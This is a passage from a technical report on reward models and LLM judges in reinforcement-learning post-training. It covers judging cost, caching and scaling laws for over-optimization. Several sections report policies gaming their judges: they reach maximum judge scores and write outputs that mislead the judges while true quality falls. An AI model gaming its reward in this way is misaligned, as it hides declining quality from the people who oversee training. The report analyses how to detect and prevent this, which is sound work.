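| Reasoning judge, circle, both orders, eight votes | 16,384 | 4.30 | 16.4 | 331 | 40 |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs, both orders, eight votes | 57,344 | 15.1 | 57.3 | 1,158 | 139 |

All the rows assume an 8-billion-parameter model, leave out the judge's instructions, and count each input as read once, even when the judge votes on it eight times. The idealised times assume that an H100 runs at full speed, generates 128 judgments at once and fetches a key-value cache the size of Llama 3.1 8B's, about 131,000 bytes per token. Real systems are slower, so the ratios between rows are more useful than the minutes.

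Reasoning adds much more time than its operation count suggests. The pointwise reasoning judge performs 1.8 times as many operations as the classifier but takes six times as long. Comparing all pairs with an answer-only judge requires six times as many operations as pointwise reasoning but takes less than twice as long, because nearly all of those operations are spent reading input.

The length of the reasoning is the largest factor, since it raises the number of generated tokens per call from one to 1,000. Taking eight votes is the next largest in this example. Comparing all pairs of eight responses takes 3.5 times as many calls as scoring each one, and judging each pair in both orders doubles that. If each pair is judged once, the factor for n responses is (n − 1) ÷ 2, which exceeds the factor of eight from voting when n is greater than 17.

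Whether this matters depends on how long the rest of the training step takes. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed steps of the same size, with 128 prompts and eight responses each, for a 14-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge on 32 GPUs. Generating the responses took 71% of the time, judging them 7%, and updating the weights 22%. If judging took seven times as long and nothing else changed, it would take about a third of the step. With eight votes as well, it would take about four fifths. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), each problem in the batch needed 1,024 judge calls, and judging took about 85 seconds of a 413-second step.

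### Lowering the cost

A server can cache the internal states of text it has processed and reuse them for any later input that begins with the same text. If all eight responses to a prompt go to the same classifier, it needs to process the 500-token prompt only once, which cuts the input tokens processed in the worked example by about a third. For all pairs in both orders, caching can cut them by 56%, because each response comes first in seven comparisons, which can all reuse the states for the prompt and that response. The shared text has to come first in the template, because an instruction at the top that changes from call to call prevents any reuse.

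Caching the prompt doesn't reduce the number of tokens a model has to generate, so it helps a reasoning judge much less. When Wu and colleagues reused the cached states of a prompt their model had already processed, the wait for the first token of reasoning fell from 94 to 36 milliseconds, but the total time hardly changed.

Shorter reasoning reduces generation time, which is the larger part of the inference time. In the pointwise example, cutting the reasoning from 1,000 to 500 tokens lowers generation time from 112 to 51 seconds. This is a reduction of slightly more than half because the key-value caches are smaller too. Developers should check how the cut affects accuracy, especially in mathematics and code, where reasoning helps most.

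A smaller judge needs fewer operations and less memory traffic for every token. Xie and colleagues trained a linear head on the frozen internal states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o's labels for 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. They then trained one policy against this model and another against an 8-billion-parameter generative judge that wrote yes-or-no verdicts:

| Judge | Judge time | Elapsed training time | Policy's score |
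|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, linear head | 2.33 hours | 8 h 52 min | 0.643 |
| 8B, generative | 24.98 hours | 11 h 12 min | 0.594 |

Judge time fell by a factor of 10.7, but the whole run was only 1.26 times faster because the judge calls ran in parallel, and generating the policy's responses and updating the policy took as long as before. The better policy score is weaker evidence for the small judge than it looks, since GPT-4o also graded the policies and the generative judge wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. Using a linear head on the 8-billion-parameter model as the judge produced a policy that scored only 0.506, below the policy trained with the generative judge of the same size.

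*PAIR* (2026) replaces the separate judge with linear heads applied to internal states already in the cache. It estimates that computing 770,000 rewards over 500 training steps takes about 2.5 minutes, compared with 107 GPU-hours for a language model judge. The heads still need to be trained beforehand.

Judging can also start while the policy is still writing other responses. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, give the times for K batches that each take g seconds to generate and r seconds to judge:

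- one after the other: K · (g + r)
- overlapping: g + r + (K − 1) · max(g, r)

If eight batches each take 30 seconds to generate and 10 to judge, overlapping the two steps cuts the total from 320 to 250 seconds, because only the last batch's judging adds to the time. The formula assumes that the judge runs on separate GPUs and that every batch takes the same time.

Gao and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times from this kind of overlap with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies also had higher limits on response length, so generation took up more of each step and overlap helped less. The runs used code tests and rule-based checks as well as a judge, so overlapping the judge's work accounts for only part of the speed-up.

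Pointwise judging is easier to overlap with generation than pairwise comparison is, because a judge can score each response as soon as it is finished. If the judge compares all pairs in both orders, 14 of the comparisons in a group of eight can't start until the last response is finished.

### Reasoning only about close calls

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* uses one pairwise model in two modes, a fast mode that gives only an answer and a slow mode that reasons first. Wu and colleagues trained the fast mode first, on 20,000 preference pairs. They then added "tie" to the end of the prompt as a signal to reason, and trained the slow mode with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising a wrong format. Without the fast-mode training, the 4-billion-parameter version often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1% instead of 69.4%.

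The model always starts in the fast mode, and two numbers determine whether it goes on to reason. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second is the average of −log(probability) over the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B, which is low when some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't verdicts. The thresholds are the averages of these numbers over training pairs that the model judged correctly in the fast mode. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they are 0.642 and 15.1. A verdict with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has a gap of 0.5, which is below the first threshold.

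According to the paper, the model reasons only if both numbers fall below their thresholds. That rule should send fewer pairs to reasoning than either test alone, and so save more tokens, but it saved fewer in all six of the paper's comparisons. If the combined rule used the same thresholds as the single tests, the results fit a rule where the model reasons when either number is low. A developer should therefore check the published code before copying the rule.

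The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model in percent. The savings are relative to reasoning about every pair.

| Benchmark | Fast only | Always reasoning | Hybrid | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3 | 35.2 |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5 | 27.1 |

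The hybrid matched reasoning on every pair while using 22.5% fewer tokens. Its lead on JudgeBench was four judgments out of 700. The hybrid's rule for choosing a mode sent 61% of pairs to reasoning, including 96% of those where reasoning could correct an error by the fast mode. The rule missed 64 such errors among 14,632 pairs because the fast mode was confident in its wrong answers.

Most of the savings came from easy pairs. On RM-Bench, the hybrid saved 54% of the tokens on safety pairs, where reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, but 14% on mathematics pairs, where reasoning raised it by 13.7 points. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt are often close in quality, so savings are likely to be smaller in reinforcement learning than on RewardBench. A training step also has to wait for the pairs that need reasoning, so the hybrid reduces GPU load more reliably than it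 shortens the step.

A good sequence classifier can score nearly as well as the hybrid without generating any text. Wu and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier from the same model family, with an average of 83.2%, 1.1 points below the hybrid, though it was trained on about 20 million annotations. They tested only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only on pairs. To use the hybrid in GRPO, a developer would have to convert its verdicts into rewards. Win counts would be safer than probabilities because one group would contain verdicts from both modes.

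### Training on pairs, rewarding one response at a time

Bai and colleagues use preference pairs only to train the reward model, which avoids the computation needed for comparisons during reinforcement learning. They work on image generation and editing, but the same argument applies to text. They trained one image generator with groups of 24 images, so each group needs 24 pointwise judgments. Comparing all pairs in a group would take 276 judgments, or 552 when judging each pair in both orders.

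Their second argument concerns consistency. When they reversed the order of two edited images, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B changed its preference in 54.7% of pairs, although its accuracy was about 51% in each order. A 72-billion-parameter model did so in 25.5%. Both models were prompted but not trained as pairwise judges, so the result doesn't show that a trained pairwise model would be as unreliable.

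Bai and colleagues' reward model takes one image, writes a checklist specific to the request, answers each item yes or no, and gives a score from 0 to 10. It learned this format from about 48,000 annotated cases. The researchers then trained it on about 4,000 preference pairs, sampling eight evaluations of each image.

Much like IRPM, the method Song and colleagues used for text, the reward compares each evaluation's score with the other image's average. The main difference is that GRPO computes the advantages over all 16 evaluations together. Here too, a Bradley-Terry reward drove the scores to the ends of the scale.

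Training on pairs raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% on one image-generation benchmark and from 53.0% to 58.2% on its image-editing counterpart. The image-generation figures exclude ties, which made up 20.7% of the final model's results. With each tie counted as half correct, its accuracy was 63.9%.

The 9-billion-parameter model did about as well as an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model when used to train an image editor, scoring 4.52 against 4.51 on one benchmark. At equal output length, the smaller model would need an eighth of the operations. Bai and colleagues didn't also train a generator on pairwise rewards, so their results support the saving but can't show whether it lowers quality. The gains from win counts in Wang and colleagues' text experiments suggest it might.

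### Delay and hosting

The weight update normally waits for every reward, including the slowest judgment, and a token total doesn't show how long that judgment takes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with the policy's responses, the slowest of which determine how long a step takes. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the longest response was 25 to 32 times the median length.

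A judge's reasoning can also run long. If one of the 1,024 judgments in the worked example took 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the total would rise by only 0.7%, but that judgment would take at least 40 seconds. In a knockout, each round lasts as long as its slowest judgment. A length limit caps the delay but leaves some judgments without a verdict.

The judge also occupies memory even when it is idle. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-parameter judge needs 64 GB and a 70-billion-parameter judge needs 140 GB, not counting the key-value cache. A mixture-of-experts judge needs all its weights in memory, although it uses only some of them to process each token. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion per token. It fits on one H100 because most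 of its weights are stored in about four bits each. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, which corresponds to a 66% increase in GPU-hours, from 35 to 59.

A GPU reserved for the judge is often idle. In the *RollPacker* experiments, its processors were busy only about 22.6% of the time because finished responses arrived in small batches. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. To make room, they kept at least half of the judge's weights in the computer's main memory and copied them to the GPU layer by layer as needed. Copying one layer while the GPU worked on another made judging up to 1.4 times faster than doing one after the other. Sharing requires fewer GPUs, but the software Gao and colleagues used for it doesn't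 guarantee that an error in one process won't affect the other, so a fault in the judge could also stop the policy.

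## How the choice of reward model affects the trained policy

Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Two reward models that are equally accurate on a benchmark can still train very different policies, because they can make different errors on the new responses the policy writes during training.

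### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would take more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a *reference judge*, a stronger model whose judgments count as the truth in an experiment. Their reference judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of them to train sequence classifiers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each classifier, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, and scored the responses with both the classifier and the reference judge.

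The classifier's score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gain in the reference score follows these curves:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall earlier. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and disappears when d is 4. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so the peak comes at about 150 candidates and the gain disappears at about 24 million. Few developers would sample that many, but reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy away from its starting model for as long as the run lasts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted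 results with up to 60,000.

Larger classifiers had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. In the example, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. More preference data also helped, although classifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training for one epoch on four times as much data improved results, but training for four epochs on the same data did not. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

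Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the reference score at any given distance from the starting model. It only kept the policy from moving further, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If a classifier's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the score would be a gain in true quality, so quality would keep rising with the score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a classifier may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

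These models are now old, but researchers still use the reference-judge design. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used it to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. For *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, they trained classifiers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

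√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds the limit set by the data, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. This limit rises slowly. Their bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons support only about three to ten times as many candidates in best-of-n.

In experiments with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, the improvement grew with the amount of data much as the formula predicted. According to the fitted curve, about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons came from the first 10,000. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so some of that early improvement probably came from training on more kinds of prompt. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula by training a policy.

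### Judges that learn from a reference judge's reasoning

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale applied the reference-judge design to generative judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference was OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned about each response to a general instruction and then scored it from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

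The answer-only judges learned to output the score. The reasoning judges first learned through distillation to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and its score. GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to the reference score. This stage mainly fixed their formatting, cutting the share of unusable outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers used the judges to train policies from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Every policy trained with an answer-only judge over-optimized. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their reference score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak reference score, as larger classifiers had in 2022, but neither a KL penalty nor even a 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the fall.

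Policies trained with the distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept scoring higher with the reference judge, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read the responses and found that the high scores came from outputs that misled the judges. The reference score had stopped measuring quality, so the result doesn't show that reasoning judges prevent over-optimization.

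An outside benchmark didn't reveal the problem. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, one policy based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. When such a small model outscores a much stronger one, developers should suspect the judge before trusting the result.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed data and what happened to the policies. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

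| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Over-optimized |
| Answer-only, 14B, with criteria from the reference judge | 89.7 | Over-optimized |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | Over-optimized |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Over-optimized |
| Distilled reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Distilled reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Over-optimized |
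| Distilled reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, worse than with 982 |
| Distilled reasoning, 8B, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Longer reasoning improved both agreement and the policies' reference scores. The researchers varied the length by running gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort, then trained a separate judge on each set of reasoning. The low-effort judge had about a quarter less training data than the others, which may explain a little of its lower agreement.

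Across different kinds of judge, however, agreement with the reference judge predicted over-optimization poorly. The answer-only judge with extra criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies over-optimized. The 4-billion-parameter distilled reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often than either answer-only judge, but its policies' scores kept rising. Reasoning alone wasn't enough to prevent over-optimization, since the judges trained only by reinforcement learning also reasoned and their policies over-optimized. Size also mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning judge declined, although less severely than those trained with an answer-only judge of the same size.

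Liu and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges and rewarded each response by its share of wins against the rest of its group. On fixed pairs, the reasoning judge was right 94.8% of the time and the answer-only judge 90.0%. The policies followed the same pattern as with pointwise judges. Training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge, roughly in line with the extra calls needed to compare all pairs.

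### When answer-only judges trained the better policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reached nearly the opposite result for creative writing. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B as a reference judge to give answer-only verdicts on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 other pairs, which the researchers used to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

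The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the verdicts through supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict. The reference judge writes no reasoning for them to imitate. Distilling reasoning from the original Qwen3-32B into a 4-billion-parameter judge raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO.

The researchers trained the policies with online DPO and saved stories every ten steps for about 460 steps. The reference judge compared each pair of stories in both orders. The researchers discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts and converted the remaining results into Elo ratings.

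On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But the answer-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
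| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight cover only the uncertainty from comparing saved stories. They don't show how much the results might differ if training were repeated, because each setting had one training run per judge.

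Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more, losing an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its reference rating fell from 803 to 501. By step 460, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a reference rating of 542.

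The most accurate version of a judge wasn't always the best one to train against. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy against each version. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%. This is one comparison with no repeated runs, so it doesn't show that stopping a judge's training early generally helps.

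Larger judges usually helped, even when larger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest rating with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Larger policies peaked earlier when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their peaks at the end of the run. The 2022 experiments found almost no such effect, but they compared only two policy sizes and measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps.

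A check with a second judge, Qwen3-235B, was inconclusive. It compared stories from the highest-rated versions of the 4-billion-parameter policies, on 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes. It preferred the answer-only judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The Elo leads of 135 and 269 points in those two settings would imply about 60 wins out of 80. The advantage was therefore much smaller under the second judge than under the reference judge, and there was perhaps none.

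### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so the disagreement has several possible explanations.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the reasoning judges | Distillation from the reference judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Training of the answer-only judges | Supervised fine-tuning on scores | Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts |
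| Judge's input | Mainly one response | Two responses |
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | Trained Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Policy training | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Domain | General instructions | Creative writing |
| Judges whose policies the reference judge rated higher | Distilled reasoning judges | Answer-only judges, in seven of eight settings |

The findings conflict less when we compare only reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. These judges failed to prevent over-optimization in Liu and colleagues' study, and they usually trained worse policies than answer-only judges did in Raychev and colleagues' study. In both studies, the judges had learned to reach the right verdict on fixed data, but that accuracy didn't carry over to training a policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that such a judge may learn reasoning that supports the right verdicts on its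 training data but becomes unreliable on the policy's new responses, though they didn't test this.

One possible explanation for the distilled judges' results is that in each study the judges most like the reference judge did best. This is an inference from comparing the two papers, not a finding of either. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasons, and the winning judges had copied its reasoning. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference judge and the winning judges were all answer-only Qwen3 models trained on verdicts. A policy trained against a close copy of the reference judge would learn what the reference judge rewards, including its mistakes. Raychev and colleagues raise part of this idea, noting that their reference judge and answer-only judges may share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models.

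Several results fit this explanation. Longer reasoning made the distilled judges work more like the reference judge usually does, and the policies trained with them got higher reference scores. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the answer-only advantage shrank or disappeared under a different judge. The misleading outputs in Liu and colleagues' study also fit, because a judge that had inherited the reference judge's weaknesses would reward outputs that mislead both.

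Other results count against it. The second judge in the creative-writing study was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it should have favoured the answer-only judges' policies more clearly if model family and answer format were enough. Gao and colleagues' classifiers shared their reference judge's design and model family, yet their policies over-optimized. The distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters also failed, though it may have been too small to copy the reference judge well. GPT-4.1 also gave high scores, which shows that some misleading outputs work on judges that supplied none of the training labels.

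The explanation therefore has to define likeness more narrowly, as agreement with the reference judge on the responses the policy writes late in training. Neither study measured this reliably. Researchers could test the explanation by having both a reasoning and an answer-only reference judge rate the same saved responses from each study. If the ranking of the policies reverses when the type of judge changes, likeness probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. If it doesn't, the training method or the domain is a more likely explanation. Human ratings of the same responses would show which policies are actually better.

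### Comparisons that include a sequence classifier

Neither study tested a judge with a linear head, so neither shows whether a generative judge trains a better policy than a sequence classifier. The 2022 experiments and their 2026 follow-up tested only classifiers. Liu and colleagues' answer-only judges, like classifiers, judge without writing any reasoning, but they learned from scores instead of preference pairs and kept the pretrained output layer. Classifiers might fail in the same way as these judges, but that would need to be tested directly.

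In the matched comparison in *RRC*, the way of converting verdicts into rewards mattered more than the choice of design. *SHE* (Jiao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison from online shopping. The researchers, from Alibaba, trained a model to reason in steps about whether a product matches a customer's search. They compared three versions of the training on about 13,000 examples from their shopping site. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each relevance category and averages the categories equally.

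| Reward | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 77.04 |
| With a scalar reward model added | 77.31 |
| With a generative reward model added | 77.66 |

The generative model beat the scalar model by 0.35 points. With 13,000 examples, sampling error in a simple accuracy figure near 77% would be about the same size, and training the same model twice could easily change the result by as much. The task also limits the reward model's influence. In the paper's main experiments, human labels determined most of the reward, and the reward model judged only the first two of five steps, contributing at most 0.4 to a maximum reward of 1.8. The researchers also preferred the generative model because its written reasons helped them diagnose errors, a benefit that doesn't depend on the small difference in scores.

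### Checks before a training run

A developer can first check whether the reward model distinguishes between responses from the policy it will train. To do this, they can sample a full group for each of a few hundred prompts, score every response twice, and compare the spread of scores within a group with how much each response's score changes between the two scorings. If the two are similar, GRPO will mostly train on noise. The developer can also count ties and scores at the top of the scale, since they leave little room for the policy to improve.

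For a pairwise judge, the swap test on the same sample gives the order-flip rate. A developer should measure this rate even if the judge's training was meant to make it consistent. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts when their reasoning judge's majority verdict was right in both orders. But the bonus applied to every correct output in a group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled it almost exactly, and the judge learned nothing about consistency from it.

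Best-of-n sampling can test for over-optimization before any policy training, and it takes little compute. The developer samples several hundred responses per prompt, has the reward model choose the best from increasingly large subsets, and has a second judge rate those choices. If the second judge's ratings fall as the subsets grow, the reward model is already choosing responses that it overrates. Gao and colleagues found that a given rise in the reward model's score brought a similar change in the reference score under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But best-of-n can only select responses that the starting model already writes, so it can't find errors that a policy reaches after hundreds of updates.

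A short pilot run fills part of that gap. It is most useful for comparing two or three reward models, or several saved versions of one, because accuracy on fixed data may rank them wrongly. Liu and colleagues' full runs with reasoning judges took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge, so 100 steps would take about ten hours. A pilot of that length would have missed the most important change in those runs, which came after step 700. A good pilot result is therefore a reason to start the full run, which still needs monitoring.

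### Checks during a training run

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* points out that the reward usually keeps climbing after other evaluations have peaked. A developer deciding when to stop training therefore needs a measure that the policy isn't training against.

A developer can check the policy with a second, unrelated judge. This judge should come from a different model family, have no training on labels from the first judge or its reference, and use a different prompt. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points in either direction with 80 comparisons, as in the creative-writing check, and about five with 400. The developer should fix the prompts in advance and judge each pair in both orders, so that changes in the results reflect changes in the policy.

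A second judge can be wrong in the same way as the first, so people also need to read samples. If a fault appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example. Reading the highest-scoring responses also helps, because the reward model's errors collect there. Readers should compare responses to different prompts side by side. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy had the same opening line. A judge given two stories for one prompt can't detect that repetition, but a person reading ten stories would.

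The score spread and the order-flip rate can both change as the policy does, so they need to be measured again on fresh responses. When nearly every response earns close to the maximum, as happened in Liu and colleagues' runs, GRPO scales the tiny remaining differences up to full-sized advantages. A rising flip rate means that the reward depends more on the order of the responses. In online DPO that judges each pair in both orders, a higher flip rate also makes more pairs drop out, so the policy learns from a smaller and less typical set. Pointwise judges have no order to swap, but scoring the same responses twice shows whether their scores have become less reliable.

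The developer should write down a stopping rule before the run starts, when a promising reward curve can't yet influence the decision. For example, the second judge could compare the policy with its starting model on 400 fixed prompts every 50 steps. The run stops if the win rate is more than five points below its best value at two checks in a row, or if readers find the same fault in several responses at one check. The developer then goes back to the checkpoint with the best win rate among those where readers found no such repeated fault.

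A KL limit is simpler but harder to set in advance. In the creative-writing study, weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model raised the peak reference rating from under 400 to more than 1,100, so a strict limit would have prevented most of the improvement. Whatever rule is used to pick the final checkpoint, its score will be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. A final comparison on new prompts, judged by people, gives a fairer estimate.
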